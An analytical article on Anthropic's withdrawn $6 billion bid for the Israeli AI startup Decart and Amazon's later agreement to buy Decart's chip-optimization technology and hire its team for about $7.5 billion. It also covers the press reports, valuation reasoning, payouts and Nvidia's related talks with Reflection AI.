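Bloomberg reported on September 8 that Anthropic had decided against the purchase after due diligence. Ynet's *Anthropic walks away from $6 billion deal* gives a clear summary. Bloomberg's sources were again anonymous, and both companies again declined to comment. One source said the companies could still cooperate in other ways. Globes and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart* suggested that Anthropic might become an investor or a customer.

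Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026), published later the same day, added that the companies had signed a letter of intent, which sets out the main terms before the parties commit to a contract. Because they had signed nothing further, Anthropic could withdraw without compensating Decart.

Decart then tried to revive the talks with Nvidia, but Nvidia declined, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026), which was published in November and relied largely on Calcalist. The article gives no reason for the refusal. In September, Globes had doubted that Nvidia would return because it had just bought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for $12.9 billion. Given Nvidia's size, a lack of money seems an unlikely obstacle. Nvidia may not have wanted to make a second large purchase so soon, or it may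 have wondered what Anthropic had found before abandoning its bid.

### Explanations for Anthropic's decision

i24NEWS wrote in November that the reasons for Anthropic's exit were "not publicly established". Press coverage has offered three main explanations, with quite different support.

The subheading of Globes' article on the collapse of Anthropic's bid refers to "problems in the due diligence", but the article describes none. It repeats what it calls speculation, credited to Bloomberg, that Decart's technology may have impressed Anthropic less on a closer look, that Anthropic may have decided it could develop something similar or buy a similar company for less, or that Decart's business may have been too small. Colliander, who also worked from Bloomberg's report, writes that the report named no deciding factor and did not show whether Anthropic objected to the price or to something it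 had found. CTech's summary states that Anthropic decided against buying Decart after "reviewing its business and technology", but gives no reason for the decision.

The only direct evidence of a flaw is that the inspection came before the withdrawal. An inspection could have found problems with Decart's unaudited speed and cost figures, which Anthropic was better placed than most to check. Anthropic's accountants would also have seen where Decart's revenue came from. Calcalist estimated that revenue at several tens of millions of dollars, with uneven growth that depended largely on projects for chip makers. Decart had described a business closer to selling licenses that customers renew every year, which are worth more to a buyer than one-off projects. But Anthropic wanted the software for its own use, so a disappointing sales record probably mattered less to it than the software's results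 on its own chips.

In the most plausible version of this explanation, Anthropic found DOS good but not far enough ahead of its own software. That fits with Anthropic's hiring and doesn't require a hidden defect. It is still a guess, and Anthropic knew a lot about its own engineers when it made the offer.

Sources close to Decart told Globes that Anthropic liked the company's technology but insisted on moving its center of operations to San Francisco, and that the founders refused. Under Anthropic's plan, the roughly 100 employees at the Israeli development center would have moved to California through personal agreements. Globes also reported that the demand covered a large part of the staff and possibly the intellectual property.

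The founders' reported refusal to leave Tel Aviv is the most specific explanation and the only one that reporters attribute to people close to either company. Those people also had a reason to prefer it, because it implies that Decart wasn't rejected for its technology, and Decart's owners would want the next buyer to hear that.

Earlier coverage doesn't fit the account well. On August 16 Calcalist expected Anthropic to open a development center in Israel around Decart, perhaps in Decart's Tel Aviv offices, and The Jerusalem Post still described this expectation after the deal collapsed. Israeli reporters may have assumed it. Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* noted that Anthropic had until then served Israel mainly through sales representatives in Ireland, so there was no local engineering office for the team to join. Anthropic may also have raised the demand late, or asked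 at first for only some of the engineers to move.

The founders' 64% share of a $6 billion sale would have been worth about $3.8 billion, and possibly far more after Anthropic's listing. Some people turn down that much money to stay where they live, especially if they expect other offers. The engineers' willingness to move may have mattered as much as the founders' own. Anthropic would have been paying largely for people, and the founders couldn't have promised that 100 employees and their families would move to another continent.

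On June 1, Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, which was reportedly expected in September or October. Globes described market speculation that Anthropic was worried about making too large a move before the listing and about a fall in its share price. Colliander argued that a company about to list wants to show low costs and restraint in acquisitions, and that buying Decart would have helped Anthropic show low costs but made it harder to show restraint.

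These are inferences by commentators, and no source inside either company supports them. In August, Dina had used the same listing to explain why Anthropic was bidding, since investors would look closely at its computing costs. Because the listing could explain both the offer and its withdrawal, it is a weak explanation for either. Anthropic had also filed for the listing more than two months before the offer became public, so it was hardly a surprise.

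The size of the deal doesn't convincingly explain why Anthropic abandoned the bid either. Six billion dollars was about 0.6% of Anthropic's private valuation, and Sacra reports that Anthropic discussed paying roughly $7 billion for MatX. If it was considering that purchase in late August, it can't have ruled out all large deals before its listing, though it may have been unwilling to do two at once.

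The listing could have affected the deal in more concrete ways. Calcalist suggested that the negotiations may have contributed to a delay in publishing Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a listing. If most of the payment was in shares, Anthropic may also have become less willing to part with them at a price well below what it expected the public to pay. Either could have made a deal that looked acceptable in July unattractive by September, but there is no report that either did.

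### What another buyer could learn from it

A company considering Decart after September 8 had to ask whether Anthropic had seen something bad. A buyer that has inspected a company knows more about it than outsiders do, so its withdrawal should usually lower their opinion of the company. The effect should be smaller if the buyer was likely to withdraw for other reasons.

Let *p* be the chance an outsider gave to a serious hidden flaw before the withdrawal, *a* the chance that Anthropic would withdraw if there was one, and *b* the chance that it would withdraw if there wasn't. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after the withdrawal:

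$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{withdrawal}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose the chance of a flaw is initially 20% (*p*), and Anthropic would be 90% likely to withdraw if it found one (*a*). If Anthropic had few other reasons to leave, and its chance of withdrawing without a flaw (*b*) is 30%, its withdrawal raises the chance of a flaw to 43%. If a dispute over San Francisco and the coming listing made withdrawal likely anyway, and *b* is 60%, the chance of a flaw rises only to 27%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the relocation story helped Decart so much if buyers believed it.

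The formula also treats a flaw as something that would bother every buyer, such as false performance figures, a dispute over who owns the code, or customers about to leave. But many reasons for withdrawing matter more to some buyers than to others. DOS could be worth little to Anthropic because it had its own kernels, but a lot to a cloud provider with thousands of customers who don't. A refusal to leave Tel Aviv was a problem for a company with no engineers there, but would be much less of one for Amazon, which already had operations in Israel.

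Several facts would help to separate a flaw in Decart from terms that didn't suit Anthropic:

- Test results. If Anthropic ran Claude with DOS and compared it with its own software on the same chips, the result would show whether the technology fell short, and against what standard.
- The history of the relocation demand. If it was in the letter of intent, the founders had already accepted it in principle, and their later refusal would need explaining. If it first appeared in the late drafts and the talks ended soon afterward, Globes' account becomes much stronger.
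- Any attempt to lower the price. A buyer that finds a moderate problem usually asks for a discount. Leaving without a lower offer would suggest either a very serious problem or a disagreement that money couldn't solve.
- What Anthropic did next. A license for DOS would be good evidence that it thought the software worked. The suggestion that the companies might still cooperate is much weaker, since it costs nothing to say.
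- The fate of the MatX talks. If Anthropic dropped all its large purchases at about the same time, the listing would look like a better explanation.

None of these facts is public. A serious bidder could have learned some of them by asking Decart for the drafts and test results, as far as Decart's confidentiality agreements with Anthropic allowed.

If Nvidia refused to reopen talks because Anthropic had left, its refusal adds little evidence about Decart, since both decisions rest on Anthropic's due diligence. No report says whether Nvidia carried out its own due diligence in the summer.

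Amazon had less need than most bidders to guess what Anthropic had found. It could learn a lot about Decart's technology and people from working with the company on Trainium, but much less about Decart's contracts with other customers or who owned its code, so Amazon still needed to inspect those separately.

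## The October 2026 report of Amazon's talks

The talks between Amazon and Decart became public on October 11, 2026, about a month after Bloomberg reported Anthropic's withdrawal. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon was negotiating to buy Decart in a deal that could value the startup at about $7 billion. The Journal reported that a deal could come soon if the talks did not fall apart and no other buyer stepped in.

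### What the Journal reported and left open

According to Dina, the Journal's article described Decart mainly as a maker of software that helps developers move between AI chips, and said this ability matters more as companies compete for computing power.

Nobody has identified the "people familiar with the matter," who could be executives, bankers, lawyers or investors on either side. They may have been on Decart's side, which had the more obvious reason to talk, but that is a guess. A published price might attract a rival bid, and news of Amazon's interest would reassure anyone who wondered what Anthropic had found.

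Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Its first story, which The Straits Times carried, said that neither company had responded to requests for comment. Business Standard carried a later version, *Amazon in talks to acquire AI startup Decart for around $7 billion* (2026), which said that Amazon had declined to comment outside regular business hours and that Decart still had not responded. Reuters dropped the sentence about verification from the later version but still attributed the talks to the Journal, so the change doesn't mean it had confirmed them.

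Other outlets changed Reuters' wording slightly. Wheatley wrote that the deal could be worth "up to" $7 billion and could be finished "in the coming days". Globes reported in *Amazon in talks to buy Israel's Decart at $7b valuation* (2026) that the two sides "should" sign shortly. Reuters' "around" $7 billion and "soon" proved more accurate, because Amazon took another six weeks to sign and the reported price rose to about $7.5 billion.

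As other outlets relayed it, the report did not specify several terms that affect what a $7 billion price means:

- **Cash or shares.** Decart's owners could spend cash at once, while shares might rise or fall before they could sell them.
- **The whole company or part of it.** A price that "values" Decart at $7 billion suggests a purchase of everything, including Lucy, Oasis and the money in Decart's bank account. The November agreement left out the models.
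- **Conditions.** If part of the money depends on performance targets, or on the founders staying for years, the deal is worth less to the sellers than the headline price.

It was also unclear whether Amazon had signed a letter of intent, as Anthropic had, or whether Decart had promised not to negotiate with anyone else. The Journal's mention of another possible buyer suggests that Decart was still free to take a better offer, or at least that the sources thought so.

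### When the talks began

On November 23, the day Amazon announced the agreement, Globes wrote that it followed two months of negotiation. That puts the start of talks around September 23, about two weeks after the report of Anthropic's withdrawal. "Two months" is a round figure that could mean seven to ten weeks, in which case the talks began between September 14 and October 5 and would have been one to four weeks old when the Journal reported them.

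Amazon was already interested in August. Calcalist named it as a possible buyer on August 10, and four days later Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) reported that Amazon was considering a bid in an "ongoing sale process". The second report probably repeats earlier coverage, so it adds little to Calcalist's. Neither described an actual offer from Amazon. Decart was close to a deal with Anthropic at the time.

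The talks may also have moved more slowly before the serious bargaining began. In a Hebrew commentary the day after the Journal's report, *The giant deal that made Amazon speed up its talks with the Israeli company* (Gilead, 2026), Globes wrote that Amazon and Decart had worked together for more than a year, and that their negotiations sped up after a huge deal between Nvidia and AMD, another maker of GPUs. The other reports on Amazon's talks don't mention the AMD deal, so this explanation comes from only one article.

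On November 19, Globes called the negotiations "protracted" in *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026). Two months is not long to negotiate a $7 billion purchase, so the description is odd unless Globes was counting from Amazon's first interest in the summer.

The order of events after Anthropic left is less certain because nobody has dated Nvidia's refusal to reopen talks, which i24NEWS reported in November. Decart may have turned to Amazon only after Nvidia refused, or approached both at once. The order would have affected the price, since Decart could bargain harder while Nvidia might still return.

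### How $7 billion compares with earlier prices

| Earlier price | Amount | How much higher $7 billion is |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in the August 2025 funding round | $3.1 billion | 126% |
| Valuation in the May 2026 funding round | Nearly $4 billion | About 75% |
| Offers in early August 2026, as Globes estimated them | About $5 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic's offer, as Bloomberg reported it | About $6 billion | 17% |
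| Anthropic's offer, as Calcalist reported it | About $7 billion | 0% |

Globes also calculated the 75% increase and noted that it took only five months. The percentage is approximate, because both prices are rounded and Decart never published its May valuation. The increase would be 84% if "nearly $4 billion" meant $3.8 billion, or 56% if the May valuation was the $4.5 billion that Globes first reported that month.

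The two prices were also for different things. The investors who paid $300 million in May received roughly 7.5% of the company, if the valuation included their money. Amazon would have controlled the whole company, including who else could use DOS, and buyers usually pay extra for control. At $7 billion, the May investors' stake would have been worth about $525 million. Nvidia was one of those investors, so it stood to profit from a sale to Amazon, its competitor.

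Still, a 75% increase in five months is large for a company whose valuation had risen by less than a third in the nine months before May. Decart released new models over the summer but published no revenue figures or independent tests that would explain the increase. The most visible change was that several very large companies had tried to buy it.

The 17% increase over Anthropic's offer is harder to interpret. Because of Anthropic's coming listing, $6 billion of its shares could have been worth more to Decart's owners than $7 billion in cash. Amazon's shares already had a public price, so they offered no comparable gain. If Calcalist's figure for Anthropic's offer was right, Amazon wasn't paying more than Anthropic.

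Globes repeated in October that Nvidia's unpublished offer was higher than Anthropic's. If that is true, Amazon's price may have been close to what the founders had already turned down.

### Pricing a company without published revenue

Buyers often judge a company's price by comparing it with the company's annual revenue. A company that sells for $7 billion and has annual revenue of $700 million has a revenue multiple of 10. A buyer can check whether similar companies, growing at a similar rate, sold for more or less than 10 times revenue.

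Nobody outside the negotiations could reliably calculate the price as a multiple of Decart's revenue. Using published estimates, the multiple is 140 if Calcalist's "several tens of millions" means $50 million, and 7,000 if revenue was at the bottom of Shah's range. Even 140 is extremely high for a software company, so the estimates at least show that Amazon could not have justified the price by Decart's existing sales.

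Even a precise revenue figure might not have helped Amazon much. Amazon was one of Decart's customers, and its payments would stop being income once it owned the company. If Amazon also stopped licensing DOS to other cloud providers, Decart would lose more revenue. Buyers in this position can use other ways to value a company.

One is to estimate how much money the technology would save or earn for the buyer. Let *P* be the price, *n* the number of years for which the technology stays useful, and *r* the yearly return the buyer could expect from other investments. If the benefit is the same every year, the smallest annual benefit *A* that justifies the price is:

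$$A = \frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

To earn a 10% return on a price of $7 billion, Amazon would need about $1.8 billion a year for five years. It would need $2.8 billion a year if DOS stayed ahead for only three years, or $1.1 billion if it lasted ten. The 10% is an assumption, but the amount needed depends heavily on how quickly the software becomes outdated. Ten years seems optimistic for the present version of DOS, because chip makers release new designs every year or two and free software such as TorchNeuron keeps improving. The engineers could keep updating DOS, which is one reason a buyer would insist that they stay.

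As with Anthropic, only gains that Amazon couldn't achieve with its own tools should count. Amazon could also have kept licensing DOS, so the $1.8 billion would have to come from owning the technology and employing the team.

Another method is to estimate the cost of hiring similar people to build the same thing. At $7 billion for about 100 employees, Amazon would pay about $70 million per person, compared with $60 million in Anthropic's offer. Hiring 100 excellent engineers for three years at $2 million a year each would cost $600 million, less than a tenth of Amazon's price.

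The cheaper plan would be hard to staff, because very few people can write fast kernels for Trainium, and those who can may not want to join a new team at Amazon. It would also take time. If the software is worth $1.8 billion a year, waiting three years for it costs $5.5 billion in lost benefits, far more than the salaries. Adding the $600 million brings the total to about $6 billion, not much below the reported price. This calculation depends on DOS being that valuable, so it doesn't prove the price was fair, but it shows how a buyer who believes in the technology can justify paying so much more than it would cost to develop.

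Finally, buyers consider rival offers, because a seller will normally refuse to take less than someone else would pay. Decart was in a weak position on this point in October. Anthropic had left, and Nvidia either had refused to return or soon would. SpaceX and Nebius had reportedly shown interest, but there is no report that either made an offer. One might therefore have expected Amazon to bid less than Anthropic had.

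It might not have, for several reasons. Decart had raised $300 million five months earlier and, as far as is known, spent little, so the founders could afford to stay independent. They held about 64% of the shares, which made it hard for impatient investors to push them into a cheap sale. Amazon also couldn't be sure that Nvidia would stay away. And a $7 billion offer would cost Amazon less than it appeared to if much of the money was due only years later, and only if the team met its targets.

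### Reactions

Most published reaction came from journalists and columnists rather than stock analysts or investors. Wheatley thought DOS could be "very useful" to AWS but warned that another buyer might outbid Amazon. Globes noted that at the reported price, the sale would be one of the largest ever in Israel's technology industry and one of Amazon's biggest purchases in recent years.

*Amazon Is Weighing $7 Billion for an AI Startup* (2026), published on October 13 in the newsletter The Business Index, was more skeptical. It compared Anthropic to a house buyer who reads the surveyor's report and quietly walks away, after which a richer buyer offers more. It asked whether Amazon was making a shrewd bet on chips or "the priciest case of FOMO this year" (fear of missing out). The comparison is fair in that Anthropic's withdrawal was a bad sign, and Amazon was still willing to pay at least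 as much as Anthropic had been. But serious faults in a house would matter to any buyer, while some of Anthropic's possible reasons for leaving didn't apply to Amazon.

A column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Anthropic gave up after due diligence, so why is Amazon still pursuing Decart?*, published on October 15, was more favorable. The columnist joked that Decart's valuation had grown faster than its products, but argued that customers choose a chip partly for the software around it, and that Amazon would be buying an "admission ticket" to an era in which companies use many kinds of chip. The column compared Decart with Infinigence AI, a Chinese company also founded in 2023 whose software helps customers use different chips. Infinigence had just raised 2.3 billion yuan, bringing its total to 4.3 billion, or roughly $600 million. This shows that investors elsewhere were also funding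 this kind of software, but the comparison is little help in judging Decart's price, because the column didn't give Infinigence's valuation.

### From October 12 to November 22

Little new information came out for about five weeks after the first articles. On November 18, the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il reported in *Amazon is close to buying Israeli startup Decart for $7.5 billion* (2026) that the talks were in their final stage and that the companies might sign within days.

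That figure was about 7% higher than the Journal's. The difference may reflect a real increase during the negotiations, perhaps from incentives for the staff. But "about $7 billion" could also be rounded from nearly the same price, and a day later Globes was still writing "over $7 billion". No competing bid that would explain an increase became public in those weeks.

On the evening of November 18, Globes published *The engineer from Haifa who is leading Amazon's huge acquisition in Israel* in Hebrew (Gilead, 2026). It reported that Nafea Bshara, the Amazon vice president in charge of developing its AI chips, was leading the purchase. Bshara was born in Haifa, grew up in the northern town of Tarshiha and studied at the Technion, as the Leitersdorf brothers later did. He worked at the Israeli chip company Galileo, which Marvell bought for $2.7 billion, and became Marvell Israel's vice president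 of technology. In 2011 he co-founded Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015 for $375 million and which now designs Trainium.

In May, Bshara had also vouched for Lucy 2's high utilization of Trainium. The main outside endorsement of Decart's performance and the decision to pursue the company therefore came from the same part of Amazon, so the purchase does not independently confirm that the software works.

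His involvement also suggested that Amazon mostly wanted the chip software. If it had mainly wanted Lucy and Oasis, an executive responsible for its AI models or video business would probably have led the talks.

The English version of the Globes report on November 19 included some terms missing from the Journal's report. Amazon would pay in cash and stock, with incentives tied to targets over five years, and the three founders had committed to stay for that whole period. Globes expected the deal to be signed before Thanksgiving (November 26) and announced at the re:Invent conference on November 30. It was right about the signing, but Amazon announced the deal on November 23, a week before the conference.

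### Nvidia and Reflection AI

The day before the Journal's report, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy another AI startup, Reflection AI, or to invest more in it. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the American company in 2024. It develops open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own chips, and released its first, Beam, on October 5. The day before the release, Olson (2026) presented the model in *Scoop* as a challenge to both China and the largest American AI companies.

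Beam has 501 billion parameters and is meant for programming and for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Reflection hopes Beam will compete with cheap Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, and the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration hopes so too.

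Constantin (2026) writes in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that the newspaper's sources had direct knowledge of the talks. They said the discussions were at an early stage and could collapse, but that an agreement might come within weeks. According to them, Nvidia could buy the whole company, buy more shares, or supply Reflection with more chips. It could also hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company, which the industry calls an "acquihire" and which would probably avoid a lengthy regulatory review.

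Bloomberg separately cited a person familiar with the matter, who said that Nvidia might increase its investment or offer computing power, and that the two sides had not agreed on terms. As Constantin and Riley relay them, neither report gave a price. Both news organizations reported talks, but only the Financial Times reported that a full purchase was possible.

Buying Reflection would probably have cost much more than buying Decart. Laskin said in April that investors had valued Reflection at $25 billion, not counting the money they were putting in. That is more than three and a half times the price the Journal reported for Decart, and nearly twice the $12.9 billion Nvidia agreed in September to pay for Hugging Face. Nvidia had already invested $800 million in Reflection.

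An acquihire had become riskier for Nvidia by then. In December 2025 the chip startup Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia in a deal reported at $20 billion, and Groq's founder and other senior executives moved to Nvidia. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured that deal to avoid an antitrust review. If Nvidia used the same structure for Reflection, regulators might well investigate that deal for the same reason.

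There was no sign of an agreement by early December, eight weeks after the first report. On November 30, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the Decart talks as at an early stage. But that blog post credits the Financial Times and Bloomberg and may only repeat their October reporting, so it is weak evidence that the talks were still going on.

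| | Decart | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Software for running models faster and on different chips | Open-weight models for programming and agents |
| Interested company | Amazon | Nvidia |
| Its existing tie to the startup | Customer and technical partner | Investor |
| Latest valuation | Nearly $4 billion | $25 billion before new money |
| Price reported in October | About $7 billion | None |
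| Stage reported in October | Deal possible soon | Early |
| Situation in early December | Agreement signed on November 23 | No agreement reported |

Decart also needed far less computing than Reflection. Reflection had agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 to use Nvidia chips, a contract worth up to $6.3 billion, and to buy another $1 billion of computing from Nebius. An investor that could also supply chips was therefore especially useful to Reflection.

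Nvidia and Sequoia Capital had invested in both Decart and Reflection. SpaceX and Nebius, which sell computing to Reflection, had reportedly considered buying Decart. These companies deal with a large part of the AI industry, so the overlap isn't surprising.

The likely motives are also similar. Chip makers benefit from software and models that make customers want their chips. DOS could make Trainium easier to adopt, while a popular open model that runs well on Nvidia's GPUs would give developers a reason to keep renting them. Beam was trained on Nvidia's GB300 systems. If this was the reasoning, Amazon and Nvidia were pursuing similar strategies, though Amazon wants customers to need Nvidia less.

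No report says that one set of talks caused or hastened the other, and the dates make this unlikely. Amazon had probably been negotiating for more than two weeks when the news about Reflection came out. The only Nvidia deal anyone has linked to the timing of Amazon's talks is the one with AMD.

The Reflection talks make it less likely that Nvidia was avoiding another large purchase so soon after Hugging Face when it refused to return to Decart after Anthropic left. About five weeks after agreeing to buy Hugging Face, Nvidia was reportedly considering a deal with Reflection, whose valuation was several times Decart's. Nvidia may only have planned to invest more in Reflection, so this isn't conclusive. But the talks make it somewhat more likely that Nvidia's reasons had to do with Decart itself, such as the price, the founders' earlier decision to leave talks with Nvidia for Anthropic, or doubts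 about what Anthropic had found.

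## The agreement Amazon signed on November 23, 2026

Amazon announced the agreement on Monday, November 23. The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL* (2026), which relies on Israeli financial outlets, dates the signing to Sunday night, and i24NEWS also reported an overnight signing. Amazon published no price and few terms, so nearly all the financial details come from unnamed sources.

### What Amazon announced and what the press reported

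Amazon announced that it would buy the technology behind DOS and hire Dean Leitersdorf, Moshe Shalev and Orian Leitersdorf along with Decart's researchers and engineers. Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026), which covers Amazon's website statement, notes that neither side disclosed the price. The deal can close only after regulators clear it.

One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Amazon would pay about $7.5 billion and was not buying Decart's AI models, according to *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Deutscher credits the price to "sources" and states as fact that the deal leaves the models out. The claim that Amazon is not buying the models, Lucy and Oasis, may therefore rest on one person's word. It is probably right, because Amazon described only the technology behind DOS, and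 a buyer also getting two well-known models would normally mention them.

Israeli newspapers described the deal more loosely. Globes wrote that Amazon would acquire Decart itself, through Annapurna Labs, and build Decart's technology into Trainium and Inferentia, another Amazon AI chip. Shahaf and Lior also described a sale of the company. This wording may just be shorthand, but it affects their estimates of who will receive the money.

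### The price and the conditions attached to it

The reports agree on $7.5 billion but not on whether it is a fixed sum. Bloomberg's source said "about" $7.5 billion, Globes "more than", and The Yeshiva World "up to". *Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart* (Faisal, 2026) relays a more detailed account from Calcalist, published shortly before the signing. In that account, Amazon pays over $7 billion in cash, stock and deferred payments, and "earnouts" (extra payments for meeting performance targets) could raise the total to nearly $7.5 billion.

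Faisal's article is a second-hand account on a little-known site, but Calcalist's version would explain why the reports differ, since journalists often quote the most that a buyer might pay. In that version, only about 7% of the price would depend on performance. Globes, however, wrote that the whole deal depends on meeting specific targets over five years, which could put much more of the money at risk. Neither newspaper described the targets.

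Reports also disagree on how Amazon will pay. Globes wrote on November 23 that the deal was in shares, while i24NEWS, citing Calcalist, reported a combination of cash and stock in several installments. A mixture seems more likely, because Globes had reported cash and stock four days earlier, and its November 23 article also says the founders might choose to take part of their payment in Amazon shares.

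The founders have committed to stay at Amazon for five years. Globes called this exceptionally long for an acquisition, because buyers generally assume that people who like founding companies will leave as soon as their contracts allow. Globes also reports that the founders will receive most of their money in the later years. Faisal, citing Calcalist, adds that they agreed not to start a competing business.

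A long delay can make the payment worth much less than its face value. Nobody has published the real schedule, but suppose Amazon owes the founders $4.8 billion and pays 10% of it at the end of each of the first two years, 20% at the end of the third, and 30% at the end of each of the last two. If the founders could earn 10% a year on other investments, those payments would be worth about $3.4 billion today. The delay would cost the founders less if Amazon promised a fixed number of shares, because they would gain from any rise in the share price while they waited, though they would also bear the loss if it fell.

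### Who receives the money

Globes calculated that the founders, who hold about 64% of Decart's shares, would split $4.8 billion, which is correct for a price of $7.5 billion. Its average of $1.5 billion per founder is slightly low, because a third of $4.8 billion is $1.6 billion. Globes also wrote that the founders and employees together hold about 70%, which leaves 6% for the employees. Six percent of the price is $450 million, the figure Gilead gives for about 100 employees. They would average $4.5 million each, though early employees of a startup usually hold far more shares than recent ones.

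The remaining 30% would bring the investors about $2.25 billion, or nearly five times the $456 million they put in. Their returns would vary greatly by round. The table leaves out the first $3 million, from December 2023, because no valuation was published for that round:

| Round | Invested | Approximate share now | Value at $7.5 billion | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, October 2024 | $21 million | 17% | $1.26 billion | 60 |
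| Series A, December 2024 | $32 million | 6% | $430 million | 13 |
| Series B, August 2025 | $100 million | 3% | $220 million | 2.2 |
| Series C, May 2026 | $300 million | 7.5% | $560 million | 1.9 |

These estimates assume that each published valuation included the new money and that only later funding rounds reduced the earlier investors' stakes. The four holdings add up to about 33%, above the 30% implied by Globes' figures, so at least one estimate is too high. The newest investors, including Nvidia, would still nearly double their money in six months. CTech's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* lists Sequoia Capital, Zeev Ventures and Benchmark as taking part in the May round too, so those firms would profit on the shares they bought then as well as on their cheaper early shares.

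These calculations all assume that Amazon is buying Decart's shares. If it is buying Decart's technology instead, the payment goes to the company first. Decart may owe tax on the sale and may keep some money to run its models, and only the rest would reach the shareholders. Amazon may also pay part of the $7.5 billion directly to the founders and engineers for staying, which would leave the investors with less than 30% of the total. The five-year condition suggests that at least some of the money works this way, since the investors would not be working at Amazon. The $4.8 billion is therefore a rough estimate of the founders' payout, which could be higher or lower.

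The tax estimates are even less certain. Globes put the founders' tax at up to NIS 5.5 billion, using Israel's top capital gains rate of 30% and a surtax of 5%. Thirty-five percent of $4.8 billion is about $1.7 billion, which implies an exchange rate of roughly 3.3 shekels to the dollar. Globes assumed that Amazon would pay entirely in cash, although the same article describes a deal in shares. It acknowledges that tax on any Amazon shares would be due only when the founders sold them, and would depend on the price then.

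In Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires*, written about the earlier bid, the tax lawyer Racheli Guz-Lavi explained that Israel taxes people who receive shares instead of cash, and that they can postpone the tax only if the deal meets certain legal conditions. Shahaf and Lior expect the state to collect about NIS 6 billion but warn that the amount depends on many variables. One is whether the tax authority treats as salary the money that the founders must stay five years to earn. Israel taxes salary at up to 50%.

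Anthropic's offer might have made the founders richer. Anthropic went public on November 19, four days before Amazon's announcement, and the Associated Press reported that it ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. The shares in its abandoned $6 billion offer could by then have been worth more than $10 billion, if the contract had priced them at the earlier private valuation. Gilead wrote that the gap between the two offers had narrowed but they still differed significantly in when the founders could collect and in the conditions for employees. Anthropic had left the talks more than two months earlier, so the founders weren't choosing between the two offers in November.

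### How the agreement differs from the October report

- The reported price rose from about $7 billion to about $7.5 billion, or 7%. If $7.5 billion is the maximum and the base price is only slightly over $7 billion, the part that doesn't depend on performance has hardly changed.
- Amazon is buying less. In October, Globes and other outlets relayed a plan to acquire the company. The agreement covers the technology behind DOS and a team.
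- The signing came six weeks after the first report, which had suggested that a deal could come soon.

The first two changes together mean that Amazon's price for DOS and the team rose by more than 7%. If Amazon had bought the whole company, it would also have received Decart's cash. If Decart still had $300 million in the bank, a $7 billion offer in October valued everything else at $6.7 billion, and $7.5 billion is 12% more than that. The increase is larger if the models were worth anything to Amazon.

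According to Faisal, Calcalist wrote that Amazon entered the talks in October at about $5.5 billion, before the price rose above $7 billion. i24NEWS used the $5.5 billion figure in an earlier headline, perhaps from the same source. This conflicts with the Wall Street Journal's $7 billion unless $5.5 billion was an opening offer or left out payments that the Journal's sources included. An opening offer below Anthropic's $6 billion would make sense, because Decart had just lost two possible buyers. But that would not explain why Amazon then raised its offer by well over a billion dollars when no rival bid was public.

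Faisal also cites Calcalist's report that changes to the deal's legal structure delayed the talks and that the two sides settled most of the remaining issues in the week before the signing. The change may have been from buying the company to buying its technology and hiring its staff. That would explain the delay and the absence of the models, though no report makes this connection.

### How a technology-and-team deal works

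In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer purchases a company's shares. It then controls everything the company owns, including its products and cash, and also its contracts, debts and lawsuits. A technology-and-team deal lets the buyer select what it wants, usually in these steps:

1. The buyer and the startup sign a contract for particular technology. A sale transfers ownership, while a license only gives the buyer permission to use it.
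2. The buyer offers jobs to the people it wants. They leave the startup and sign new contracts, often with shares in the buyer that they earn over several years.
3. The startup receives the money for the technology, and its board decides how much to pass on to shareholders. The buyer pays its new employees separately.
4. The startup continues to exist with whatever the buyer left behind, unless its owners close it.

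This structure suits a buyer that doesn't want the startup's other products or their risks. For example, Decart trained the first Oasis on recordings of people playing Minecraft, and a new owner of that model would take on any dispute about the recordings. No report says this concerned Amazon.

A startup that licenses its technology can usually keep using it and selling it to others. Amazon is buying the technology behind DOS rather than licensing it, so Decart would need Amazon's permission to do either.

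### The remaining company, its models and its customers

Decart presumably keeps Lucy, Oasis and its cash. It had raised $300 million six months earlier and had spent little before that, so it could probably afford to keep its models running for a while, though without its founders and most of the people who built them. It could hire new managers, sell or license the models to another company, or shut down and distribute the money. Neither Amazon nor Decart has announced what Decart will do, including whether it will stay in business.

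The position of the other staff is also unclear. Amazon's offer covers "researchers and engineers", which may not include people in sales, finance or management. Shahaf and Lior write that Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 at the time of Hamas's attack in October 2023, joined Decart's management in 2026. No report says whether he will go to Amazon. Employees who stay behind could still benefit from any shares they own, but only to the extent that Decart passes Amazon's money on to shareholders.

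Lucy may be hard to run as a separate product. Decart used DOS to develop Lucy 2.5, and the model's speed and low cost depend on kernels tuned for particular chips. If those kernels now belong to Amazon, Decart needs a license to keep using them. The contract may well include one, since sellers commonly license back technology that their remaining products need. Without a license, the live video service could become too slow or too expensive to sell. Developers who have built products on Lucy, and the car makers Decart hoped would use Oasis 3, have no public assurance that either model will stay available.

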